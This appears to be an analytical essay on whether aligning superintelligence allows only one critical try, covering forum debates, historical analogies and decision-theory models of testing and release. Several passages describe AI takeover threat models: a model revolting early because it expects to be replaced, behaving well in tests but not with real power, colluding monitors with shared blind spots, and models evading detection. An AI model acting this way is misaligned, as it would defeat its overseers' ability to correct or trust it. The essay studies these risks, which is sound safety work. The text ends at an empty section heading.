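Experiments on weaker systems may still be useful. Yudkowsky calls the view that "humanity should attempt to learn zero things by looking at earlier AIs" a straw man. He denies ever proposing to get everything right by pure theory, and he grants that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the experience of earlier probes. He claims that what people learn from systems that cannot kill them has to carry over to systems that can, and he sees no good reason to expect it to carry over well enough.

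This position is more moderate than the "nearly no data" of Ruthenis's title and easier to defend, but it is harder to settle because "enough" is a matter of degree. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that many of the people he criticizes already agree that there is a first critical try, and that the real disagreement is about how much carries over.

The same question came up in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A defender of the book had written that its authors consider present safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. The philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks an AI takeover is much less likely than they do, asked how anyone could be so confident that the work would be insufficient, since future researchers may have help from much more capable AIs and may have found ways to gain extra time. Another participant asked in return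 what made people confident that it would be sufficient.

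## Whether there is a single unrepeatable test

How well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones depends partly on how much more capable the strong ones are. If AI gains the power to disempower humanity through a long series of small improvements, developers may have many chances to find and correct their mistakes, and "one shot" would be misleading.

### The case for many tries

Barnett and colleagues object to the before/after gap by comparing AI with cars and planes, which engineers made safer by building successive versions, watching what went wrong and adjusting. They think developers can do the same with AI unless it goes almost instantly from being too weak to resist control to being strong enough to destroy humanity, and most technologies do not develop that way.

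Microsoft is their example of something between those extremes. Nobody could easily switch the company off or control it like a simple tool, but it could not easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Developers would see problems during that stage, while they could still correct them.

Barnett and colleagues' other example is genetic engineering. If people engineered their children to be smarter for many generations, the enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else easily. They think humanity would still have more than one try at making the engineering safe, because the early generations would be only somewhat smarter and people could learn from whatever went wrong with them.

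They also cite OpenAI's track record. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, its language models became much more controllable and much better at following instructions. OpenAI released models, noticed problems and patched them in later versions, without finding a general solution to alignment.

This is good evidence that patching works on failures that developers can see and survive. But none of these models could have stopped OpenAI from training its successor, so they don't show what happens when a system interferes with the repair. The Microsoft example helps the critics more, because an AI that could resist control a little would be much more like the dangerous one than GPT-5 is. Developers would learn a lot from that AI if it took its opportunities to resist, but much less if it waited for better ones.

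Yudkowsky and Soares had responded to the point about slow growth with an analogy. Slow growth does little to protect people who enslave young dragons, they argue, because once grown, the dragons will act together and roast their captors. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. The analogy shows that gradual growth is compatible with a sudden revolt, but it gives no reason to expect every dragon to wait until it is grown. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon with a model that had other goals might revolt early, even with a poor chance of success, because it would have no chance later.

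*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book's core argument does not depend on a sudden jump. It describes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves, as fairly likely but not necessary to the argument.

The genetic engineering example also has a weakness, which came up in the discussion under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Enhanced children grow up, vote, become leaders and eventually run the engineering programme. If one generation turned out unusually aggressive or docile by mistake, its members would probably want later generations to be like them. Other people might notice the mistake but be unable to reverse it, because the most influential people would not regard it as a mistake. A single enhanced person would not pose this problem. Something similar could happen with AI if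 each generation of models helps to train the next.

### The Maginot Line

Yudkowsky answers the continuity objection by returning to the example of France's Maginot Line. He imagines an official in 1929 who denies that France has only one try at the coming war. The official says that French and German soldiers will clash many times, and that France will not fall as soon as one French soldier is killed. The official adds that the army has learned from the First World War, and that any invasion will be continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, so the French can learn as it happens.

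All of this could be true, and France could still lose the war without getting another try. Yudkowsky calls the official's reasoning a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must be like its parts. An army's ability to recover from a lost skirmish doesn't show that the country can recover from a lost war. He also gives the example of a shoe company, which can make many attempts at designing a good shoe but usually gets only one at becoming a successful company before the money runs out. Likewise, developers may retrain their models thousands of times, and all that work may still amount to one attempt at surviving superintelligence.

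The point about battalions fails for a different reason. Once the first German troops had come through the Ardennes, France had only weeks to respond, too little time for anyone to redesign and rebuild what had taken years to build. A later commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* identified this difference in speed as the reason gradualness did not help.

Gradual change therefore gives people another try only if, after a clear warning, they have time to understand the fault, repair it and check the repair before the point of no return. The OPERA physicists took about five months after their announcement to trace a badly connected cable, in equipment they could open and inspect. But developers can retrain a model far faster than France could build a fort, and AI assistance may make the work faster still. The French example shows that even gradual change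 can happen too fast for people to correct a fault in time. Whether this will happen with AI depends on how fast AI changes and how fast people can correct its faults, and nobody knows either speed yet.

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had the military history partly wrong. One cited the historian Bret Devereaux, who writes that the Maginot Line was meant to push a German attack into the Low Countries, where the Allied armies could meet it. The Germans did attack there, but they also came through the Ardennes, broke through a weak part of the front and encircled the Allies. Another commenter replied that French war games had revealed this danger and that the high command had dismissed it. That keeps most of the example intact but changes its lesson somewhat, because the French ignored a partial test that had given the right answer.

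Germany had only one try as well, and its plan worked. A side can win a war by making fewer mistakes than its opponent, so having a single try does not by itself make failure likely. One reader asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would face the same difficulty and so probably fail on its first attempt. Another participant doubted that a failed attempt would lead people to prevent all later ones. If that is right, people would have to stop every attempt, because AIs could fail several times and still try again.

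### A first try or a last try

The word "first" is also open to objection. The first general AI systems are too weak to disempower humanity, and today's models are already fairly general, so developers will have had many attempts at aligning such systems before one becomes stronger than everyone else combined. If "first try" refers to the system that ends human control, "last try" would be a better name. AIs would probably have done much of the research behind that system, too, so it is debatable whether the try would be humanity's.

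Yudkowsky, though, uses "first" to mean the first try under new conditions. The Second World War was France's second war with Germany in a generation, but the first fought with the weapons of 1940. Similarly, a model that can do something no earlier model could is a first try, however many models came before it. "Last try" fits only if the attempt fails, since people who succeed will go on to build more systems. The point about AI researchers is a good one about who does the work, but people would still suffer the consequences of a mistake and might find it harder to check designs they had not produced.

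In the comments, Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics, asked whether people have more than one shot at solving any extinction threat, such as a giant asteroid, extreme global warming or genetically engineered psychopaths. He argued that if deflecting a small asteroid counts as a first try at deflecting a large one, the large asteroid is not a one-shot problem. By the same reasoning, humanity's first try at surviving AI may as well have been GPT-2 in 2019. If "one-shot" means only that extinction is irreversible, calling an extinction threat "one-shot" adds no information.

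The best answer came from a commenter who distinguished critical tries from time limits. In a critical try, the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid that is years away sets a time limit, because people may be able to launch a mission, see it fail and launch another. But relying on a shield close to the Earth is a critical try, because people can find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives, too late to build a better one. Launching a superintelligence is also a critical try, because the system may stop people from launching another. Used this way, "one-shot" does add something, because it describes what happens when an attempted solution fails.

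Another participant treated being "first" as a matter of degree. The less an attempt resembles all the earlier attempts put together, the more it counts as a first try. On this view, there can be a series of one-shot problems. For example, humanity might deflect an asteroid with ten years' warning, then face a similar one with six months' warning, and then one too big for all the world's nuclear weapons to stop. Experience with the earlier asteroids would help each time, but might not help enough.

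### Using AIs to police one another

If the world contains many powerful AIs, the others might stop one that turned against people, and people would survive to try again. Yudkowsky replies that this arrangement would itself be untried, and that if it failed, everyone would die. He also doubts that it would work, because if nobody knows how to align any of the AIs, none of them has a reason of its own to protect people. They could agree to divide resources in a way that suited all of them better than keeping the Earth habitable.

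His reply shows that adding more AIs does not remove the critical try, but adding them may still lower the risk. How much depends mostly on whether the AIs would fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that three AI monitors each miss 10 percent of takeover attempts. If their failures are independent, only 0.1 percent of attempts get past all three. If they always fail on the same attempts, 10 percent still do, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may well share blind spots. They might also cooperate deliberately, one of the possibilities that Carlsmith distinguishes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Developers can measure shared blind spots in weaker models, but deliberate cooperation is harder to test for, because the models may have no reason to cooperate until a takeover could succeed.

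### The 2026 exchange about how much carries over

When Yudkowsky published his post on irretrievability on 4 May 2026, commenters reopened an argument from 2022. That year the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often blurred the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, commented at the time that Yudkowsky's framing downplayed trial and error on non-critical tries. He added that AIs might start deceiving people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond.

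Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, quoted both men in 2026 as examples of people who had answered a weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky makes. Another participant compared this to telling a painter who asks whether sales will cover the rent that selling paintings brings in money. The painter wants to know whether the money will be enough, just as Yudkowsky asks whether people will learn enough.

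Another commenter reread the 2022 text and at least partly defended Christiano and Marks. Yudkowsky had written there that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but elsewhere in it he was extremely negative about what they could learn from that information. The commenter judged that Christiano had exaggerated mildly and that Marks had summarized the text accurately.

Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, thought the dispute had become quantitative, and he saw nothing in Yudkowsky's post that could settle how well results would transfer. I think he was right. Historical examples such as France and Mars Observer can show that transfer sometimes fails, but not how often it will fail for AI.

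Marks expects some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, so he agrees that there will be critical tries. But he thinks these probabilities depend heavily on what people do beforehand with weaker AIs. People can study alignment on these AIs, use them to do safety research, and strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how much time is available, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. This process repeats at each new level of capability until either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can deal with everything that follows. In Marks's opinion, Yudkowsky does not engage in his writing with the most plausible reasons for expecting this preparation to work.

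Another commenter questioned whether the danger would end with a handover. If AIs kept improving, most increases in capability would come afterwards, with little human involvement. Competing AIs would then have to build well-aligned successors, and each generation of successors would have to do the same.

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also expects several critical tries but is much more pessimistic. Each generation of AIs would help build the next, so one misaligned generation could undo the success of an aligned one. He shares the concern that an AI may behave well in tests and differently once it has real power. He suggested that long discussions with thousands of copies of itself might change its mind. He added that developers tend to change several parts of a model's design and training at once, and that even small changes in rocket design have caused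 unexpected failures.

Kokotajlo guessed that there was an 80 or 90 percent chance that AI companies racing one another would fail. His overall estimate of disaster was lower, because governments might agree on rules that slowed the race. He acknowledged that he had no good quantitative method for arriving at these numbers.

Yudkowsky once illustrated the problem with numbers of his own. Suppose that two dozen things change between the systems whose failures people can survive and those whose failures they cannot. Twelve of the changes cause visible problems early, researchers foresee and simulate six more, and the last six surprise them. He concluded that if only two thirds of their solutions survive the surprises, everyone dies. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organization Redwood Research, saw no reason to expect two dozen changes at once, since machine learning does not usually have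 many large jumps of that kind. Someone else objected that good safeguards back each other up, so two thirds of them working might be enough. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore needs the extra assumption that people depend on every solution working.

### Adding up the risk over several steps

The disagreement becomes clearer if one treats the path to superintelligence as a series of steps. Let $p_i$ be the probability that step $i$ causes an irrecoverable failure, given that people have survived all the steps before it. Their chance of surviving that step is $1-p_i$, and their chance of surviving all $n$ steps is the product of these numbers. The probability of at least one irrecoverable failure is therefore

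$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The table applies this to ten steps, with a 2 percent risk at the first. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from AI.

| How the risk changes | Risk at the tenth step | Total risk over ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves at each step | 0.004% | About 4% |
| Stays the same | 2% | About 18% |
| Grows by half at each step | About 77% | About 96% |

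The first row roughly fits the view that developers will learn faster than the danger grows. Barnett and colleagues have roughly this view in mind when they point to the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The last row roughly fits the view that each generation of AI will be harder to understand and better at hiding its aims. Neither view requires a sudden jump, since the risk changes smoothly in every row. Neither row has a single decisive step, although the last few steps account for much of the total in the last row, where the risk grows. After seven steps in that row, the total is still only about 50 percent.

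A long run of safe steps does surprisingly little to show which row is correct. People would survive the first five steps with a probability of about 96 percent if the risk halves and about 76 percent if it grows. By Bayes' rule, surviving all five multiplies the odds in favour of the halving risk by only

$$\frac{0.96}{0.76}\approx 1.26.$$

Near misses would be much more informative than survival alone. If developers repeatedly caught models in attempts that came closer and closer to succeeding, they would have reason to believe the risk was growing. It would be encouraging if such attempts became rarer, unless the models had merely become better at avoiding detection.

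Kokotajlo gave a simpler example in which two independent critical tries, each with a one in three chance of failure, carry a total risk of 56 percent. Another commenter pointed out that if people never stop taking such risks, the risk on the $n$th try must shrink faster than $1/n$. Otherwise eventual failure is certain, because the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit.

Even if the risk shrinks faster than $1/n$, eventual failure can be certain, as it is when the risk is proportional to $1/(n \ln n)$. There is a lasting chance of survival only if the risks add up to a finite total. But eventual failure can take a very long time to become likely. If the risk starts at 2 percent and falls as $1/n$, the chance of at least one failure in a million tries is only about 25 percent. For the next few decades, the size of the first risks and how fast they fall matter far more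 than what happens after infinitely many tries.

The formula covers only irrecoverable failures, and people also disagree about which failures are irrecoverable. One commenter thought the main question was whether a badly aligned AI would be scheming to gain power. An AI that merely cheats on its tasks or generalizes badly might do serious harm without preventing people from fixing it. If most alignment failures are recoverable, each $p_i$ could be small even though failures are common.

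### Taking smaller steps and limiting the damage

People can influence these probabilities. A proposal from March 2026 therefore aims to make the development of superintelligence more repeatable. It accepts that every technical plan for aligning a superintelligence, whether based on theory or experiment, involves a step into the unknown, because all the evidence comes from a world without one. So it recommends making each step smaller and each failure easier to survive.

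Developers would train models only slightly more capable than the previous ones. Ideally, they would not start on a new model until they could show that the current one was adequately aligned and explain why. They would also write down theories that predict what happens when a model gains a particular ability, test those theories on past models and build a record of successful predictions. General relativity had such a record by the time LIGO switched on. Continuously measuring each model's behaviour and effects would help developers notice when a prediction failed.

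To limit the damage from failures, weaker but trusted AIs would monitor the new model, and governments and companies would improve cybersecurity, prepare for pandemics and build backups for critical systems. Kokotajlo suggested similar measures in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. Very realistic tests would make the real case less of a first try, provided the AI could not recognize them as tests. Redundant safeguards and monitoring would make the real case less critical. He also suggested paying AIs to cooperate, so that a misaligned one would have less to gain from a takeover.

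Making the steps smaller does not by itself reduce the total risk. Twenty steps with a 1 percent risk each give the same total of about 18 percent as ten steps with a 2 percent risk each. If developers divide one step with a 20 percent risk into ten, each smaller step must have a risk below about 2.2 percent for the total to fall. The benefit comes from what developers learn between steps, so they need enough time to study each model and must be willing to change course because of what they find.

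Containing failures reduces the total risk more directly. If defences made half of the irrecoverable failures recoverable, the constant risk of 2 percent per step would fall to 1 percent, and the total over ten steps would fall from about 18 percent to about 10 percent. This assumes the defences work equally well against more capable systems, which people would again have to infer from weaker ones.

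The most difficult requirement is time. Under the proposal, developers would go as slowly as possible and wait as long as they need between models. The proposal identifies competition as probably the biggest obstacle. Kokotajlo described several war games in which the simulated AIs told company leaders that they could not reliably align the next generation without more time. The players acting as leaders refused because a rival or China would get ahead. He also hoped that reading models' internal states could turn some critical failures into ordinary ones by exposing them early. Another participant replied that a company that caught a problem this way would carry on anyway, for fear that OpenAI would catch up.

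One commenter proposed pausing at roughly human-level AI, where a failure might produce something like a very capable computer virus or a new criminal organization. Such failures would be serious enough to learn from but would not permanently disempower humanity. The pause would have to be global, including China, and people would have to judge correctly that systems at that level were too weak to defeat humanity.

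## What a test is worth when failing it ends the inquiry

Before each critical try with superintelligence, whether there is one or several, developers can release the system or hold it back. A test helps them choose only if they have the result before deciding. Decision theorists measure this help by the value of information, which is how much better a person's best decision becomes, on average, if they learn a result before deciding. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that the statistician Robert Schlaifer was already measuring it in money in 1959.

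A result that could not change anyone's decision has no value in this sense. Even an accurate weather forecast is worth nothing to a farmer who has already cut the hay and can no longer put off the harvest.

### One release, with and without a test

Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a system they have built is dangerous. Releasing it gains 1 unit of value if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, while holding it back gives 0. These numbers are invented, and many people would put the loss far higher.

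Releasing the system untested is worth, on average,

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 100 = -9.1.$$

That is worse than 0, so the developers hold back, although the system is probably safe and they are probably giving up a gain.

Suppose they have a perfect test that is harmless to run. They release the system and gain 1 if the test shows that it is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, and otherwise they hold back and get 0. Their position is therefore worth 0.9. Without the test, the best they could do was 0, so the value of information is 0.9. They should be willing to give up anything up to that amount for the test, in money or in delay.

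If the developers can test the system only by releasing it, they are back at −9.1. They will certainly find out whether it was dangerous, and the result will be as accurate as before, but it will come too late to change their decision about this release.

Much of the theory of learning by trial and error assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes. A program that chooses repeatedly among several options often does well by treating an unfamiliar option as promising until it has tried it. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that this approach works badly when a single error is irreparable, as with a fatal mistake by a surgical robot. Plaut's algorithm can decline to act, and it experiments only when it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. Roughly, it stays close to situations it already knows. A superintelligence would be far from anything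 developers know, so developers following a rule like this would not release one.

### How small the risk has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that the system is dangerous, and let $L$ be the loss from releasing a dangerous system, measured in units of the gain from releasing a safe one. Releasing is better than holding back if

$$(1-p) - pL > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

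With a loss of 100, the limit is 1/101, or about 1 percent. The developers' 10 percent is roughly ten times too high.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the same rule in odds, allowing deployment only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to $L$. The developers' odds of danger are 1 to 9 and have to fall to 1 to 100, so they need a test result that lowers them by a factor of about 11.

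Some proposals for AI regulation use a limit of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes suggestions that a "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) should explain why the probability of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level while the system is deployed. It also warns that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of and may give a false sense of security. The formula does not determine who bears the burden of proving that the risk is low enough.

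### A partial test that people survive

A perfect harmless test is too much to hope for. Suppose instead that the developers have a harmless partial test that catches 95 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. Applied to 1,000 systems like theirs, the test would give the following results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 810 | 90 | 900 |
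| Dangerous | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

Of the 815 systems that pass, 5 are dangerous, which is about 0.6 percent. That is below the 1 percent limit, so the developers release a system that passes. Of the 185 that fail, about half are dangerous, so they hold those back. The whole policy is worth

$$0.81 \times 1 - 0.005 \times 100 = 0.31,$$

about a third of what the perfect test was worth.

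The imperfect test is worth 0.59 less than the perfect one. Dangerous systems that the test misses account for 0.50 of the difference, and safe systems that the developers hold back account for the other 0.09. If the test caught 99 percent of dangerous systems instead of 95, the policy would be worth 0.71.

A slightly worse test would have no value. If it caught only 90 percent of dangerous systems, a pass would still leave a risk of about 1.2 percent, and the developers would hold the system back whether it passed or failed. In this example, a test has to catch about 92 percent of dangerous systems before its result can change their decision.

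That requirement depends heavily on the other numbers. The 95 percent test would also become worthless if the developers' initial estimate of danger were above about 15 percent, or if the loss were above 162. Nobody has a set of dangerous superintelligent systems on which to measure the catch rate, so the 95 percent would also be an estimate.

A test also has to separate dangerous systems from safe ones, a point Kaur stresses in discussing red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In one of Kaur's examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of the riskier models and 10 percent of the acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine. For the developers, the odds would fall from 1:9 to 1:81, just short of what they need. A second campaign with the same success rates would take them well past it, provided the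 two campaigns did not tend to miss the same problems. A campaign that broke 90 percent of both kinds of model would be useless for this purpose, despite its high success rate.

Kaur also calculated how little a clean record shows when harm is rare. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts. If its rate of harmful answers is either 1 percent or half that, the clean record shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If the rate is either 0.1 percent or half that, the factor is only about 1.3. For a harm that appears once in 100,000 prompts, the same record barely shifts the odds.

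### What surviving a release shows

We have assumed so far that a dangerous system causes a disaster as soon as developers release it, so a release without a disaster would prove that the system was safe. More realistically, a dangerous system might cause a disaster on some runs and not on others, and one run without a disaster would then be much weaker evidence of safety.

Suppose people think it equally likely that a system carries no risk and that it carries a 50 percent risk of disaster on each run. They run it once and survive. Survival was certain if the system carries no risk and had a probability of one half if it is risky, so by Bayes' rule the odds move from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of "no risk". The chance that the system is risky is still one in three, so the risk of disaster on the next run is about 17 percent, many times the 1 percent limit.

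Testers would have to survive six runs before the estimated risk of the next one fell below 1 percent. If the system actually had a 50 percent risk per run, they would have a 1 in 64 chance of surviving all six.

The evidence is even weaker if the suspected risk is smaller. Surviving one run at a suspected risk of 10 percent shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.11. But a 10 percent risk is much too high to accept in the worked example, so people could easily survive a release they should never have made and take their survival as reassurance.

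The danger may also continue after the release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026), which models how to pace AI development, distinguishes the hazard of advancing to a more capable system from the hazard of keeping a system in use, which builds up month by month. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap, for example 1 percent, on the existential risk that a company creates in a month from all sources. At 1 percent a month, the probability of catastrophe within a year is about 11 percent. A year without catastrophe would raise the odds of "no hazard" over "1 percent a month" by a factor of only 1.13, and it would take almost six such years to double those odds.

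These calculations assume a constant hazard, but the hazard from a system waiting for its chance would not be constant. Harm can also appear late without any deception. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for side effects that become visible only after people have used a technology on a large scale for long enough, so a trial that was too small or too short would miss them.

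### Failures that teach and passes that pay later

The worked example treats every failure as final, but people learn from failures they survive, even very bad ones. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Physicists traced the extra power to lithium-7, an isotope they had expected to contribute very little, and used what they learned in later designs.

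Suppose that nine out of ten dangerous AI systems would fail recoverably, with a loss of 5, and only one in ten would cause a loss of 100. The average loss from releasing a dangerous system is then 14.5 instead of 100, and the acceptable risk rises from 1 percent to about 6.5 percent. The developers in the example would still hold back at a 10 percent risk, but they would be much closer to releasing, even before counting what they could learn from the recoverable failures.

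A pass can also be valuable for later decisions. If developers release a system and learn that it is safe, they can release it elsewhere without worrying. With $n$ releases in all, each worth 1, the limit becomes $n/(n+L)$. At a 10 percent risk and a loss of 100, twelve releases make the gamble favourable, since $0.9 \times 12 - 10 = 0.8$.

This works only if the later releases are alike. A more capable successor would carry its own risk. Developers may also have a better choice than releasing the system untested now or giving up. If a perfect, harmless test were on its way, they could wait for it and then collect all twelve gains if the system was safe. That would be worth 10.8 on average, minus whatever they lost by waiting.

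### How large the loss is

The 1 percent limit assumes a loss of 100, and economists and philosophers who have tried to estimate a realistic figure disagree greatly.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. The right amount of risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines. At a 1 percent yearly risk, people should run the AI for 40 years if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. They would face about a one in three chance of extinction and be 55 times richer if they survived. If well-being has a ceiling that the rich are already approaching, people should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. At a 2 percent yearly risk, they should not run the AI at all under either assumption.

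In a second version of the model, people choose once between using the AI and shutting it down. Notes on Jones's lecture for Markus Academy (2023), a series of online economics talks, give the highest acceptable risk as one minus the ratio of present utility to utility after a safe release. This is the $1/(1+L)$ rule in another form. If the present situation is worth 100 and a safe release would raise it to 101, the highest acceptable risk is $1 - 100/101$, again about 1 percent.

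In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a far higher number because he does not count holding back as worth zero. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below $1 - 40/1400$, or 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

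| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| Worked example, loss of 100 | About 1% |
| Jones, 1% yearly risk, each doubling of consumption equally good | About 33% in total |
| Jones, 1% yearly risk, well-being has a ceiling | About 4% in total |
| Jones, 2% yearly risk | None |
| Bostrom, life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years | About 33% |
| Bostrom, life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | About 97% |

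Bostrom's result counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would then take away only the remaining decades of their lives, which is small next to a possible gain of 1,360 years each. Anyone who also counts future generations will put the loss much higher. If the loss is a million times the gain, the acceptable risk is about one in a million. Bostrom leaves that perspective out of the paper, and in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises against fixating on the specific numbers.

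People also disagree about the probability of danger. The worked example's 10 percent is close to the median answer in a 2022 survey of AI experts about existential risk, while the AI Futures Project gives an example in which the risk is 75 percent if companies go at full speed. Someone who starts at 75 percent would still put the risk at about 14 percent after the system passed the 95 percent test. Two people can therefore agree about a test result and disagree about whether to release the system.

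### The value of keeping the option open

In the worked example, the developers could only release the system or hold it back for good. In practice, developers who hold a system back can still release it later, but they cannot undo a disastrous release. Economists studied this asymmetry long before anyone applied it to AI.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. If people expect to learn more about its value, they have an extra reason to wait, because they can use the new information only if the wilderness is still there. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

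The 1 percent limit is too high when a better test is coming. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.5 percent. The limit then allows the system's release, which is worth $0.995 - 0.5 = 0.495$ now. If a perfect, harmless test will be ready next year, waiting for it is worth 0.995 minus the loss from delay. The developers should therefore wait unless that loss exceeds 0.5. This 0.5 is the quasi-option value. Here it equals the value of the test's information, though *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the two are distinct in general.

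Arrow and Fisher concluded that irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting, but that the benefit may still be large enough to justify an irreversible act. Their argument assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Other economists soon asked what happens if people can get the information only by developing some of the land.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, conceded that the case for some development is stronger when development itself provides information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the Californian coast to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. They thought such cases were less common than those where separate research would be enough. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. They added that much depends on how much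 development it takes to get the information.

The whole difficulty of testing claims about superintelligence may be how much the test itself puts at risk. An oil company can drill an exploratory well before developing a field, and if it finds nothing, it loses only the cost of drilling. But if we can't learn from weaker systems how a superintelligence would behave, the smallest informative experiment is to build one, and that could do as much harm as the worst possible outcome.

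### Economic models of a possibly disastrous technology

Economists have since built models of AI in which people learn over time whether the technology is harmful. Slower adoption is better in some of these models and faster adoption is better in others, mostly because the models differ in how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. People learn about the risk by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and they learn at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology.

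The model's main example starts with a 20 percent probability of disaster and assumes that any disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The best plan is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, with full adoption after about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves more quickly. In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

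If we apply their learning rule to the worked example, with a 10 percent probability of danger and the same average wait of 20 years, the probability would take about 48 quiet years to fall to 1 percent. But quiet years are reassuring only if the disaster could have happened during them, so decades without a superintelligence are not evidence that one would be safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn, and they leave both possibilities to later work.

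Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using AI. His model has two periods. The more widely people adopt AI in the first, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second. He compares this with "lab learning", his term for learning without adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how each kind of learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with no learning. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more.

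| | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning by using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists; can be faster for pessimists |
| Learning in the lab | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

With the worked example's numbers, Gans's reversible case raises the acceptable risk from 1 percent to almost 2 percent if people value both periods about equally. They accept more risk in the first period because, if nothing goes wrong, they can collect the gain again in the second.

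Learning by using AI has two benefits in this model. People who discover harm can stop it from continuing, and people who find none can carry on with more confidence. If the harm kills everyone, the first benefit disappears, because there is no second period in which to stop it. Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, not extinction, and even in his irreversible case people live on and make another decision. His argument for faster adoption is therefore reasonable for many present uses of AI, but it gives little support for releasing a system that might take over.

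In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company can learn about a technology by scaling it up or by waiting, but it cannot scale back down. The company also knows more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by setting an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information comes in. A company that stays small can still stop if bad news arrives, but the cap helps only if that news can arrive while the technology is still at a survivable scale.

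Waiting is also of little use if nobody learns anything in the meantime. In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay before launching superintelligence is short when safety research progresses very fast, because the risk soon falls to a low level. It is also often short when progress is very slow, because people keep dying while the risk hardly falls. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate.

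Li Gan tries to quantify this trade-off using the AI Futures Project's estimates. In that scenario, the most capable AI would start out about 57 times too dangerous to meet a monthly limit of roughly 1 percent. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, it would need at least 17 months to meet the limit. Under one policy, which puts safety research first and then resumes development, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. An 8 percent risk would be easily acceptable under Bostrom's formula, but not under the worked example's limit. The estimate also assumes a specific rate at which safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

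## Physics experiments that had to be judged safe before they were run

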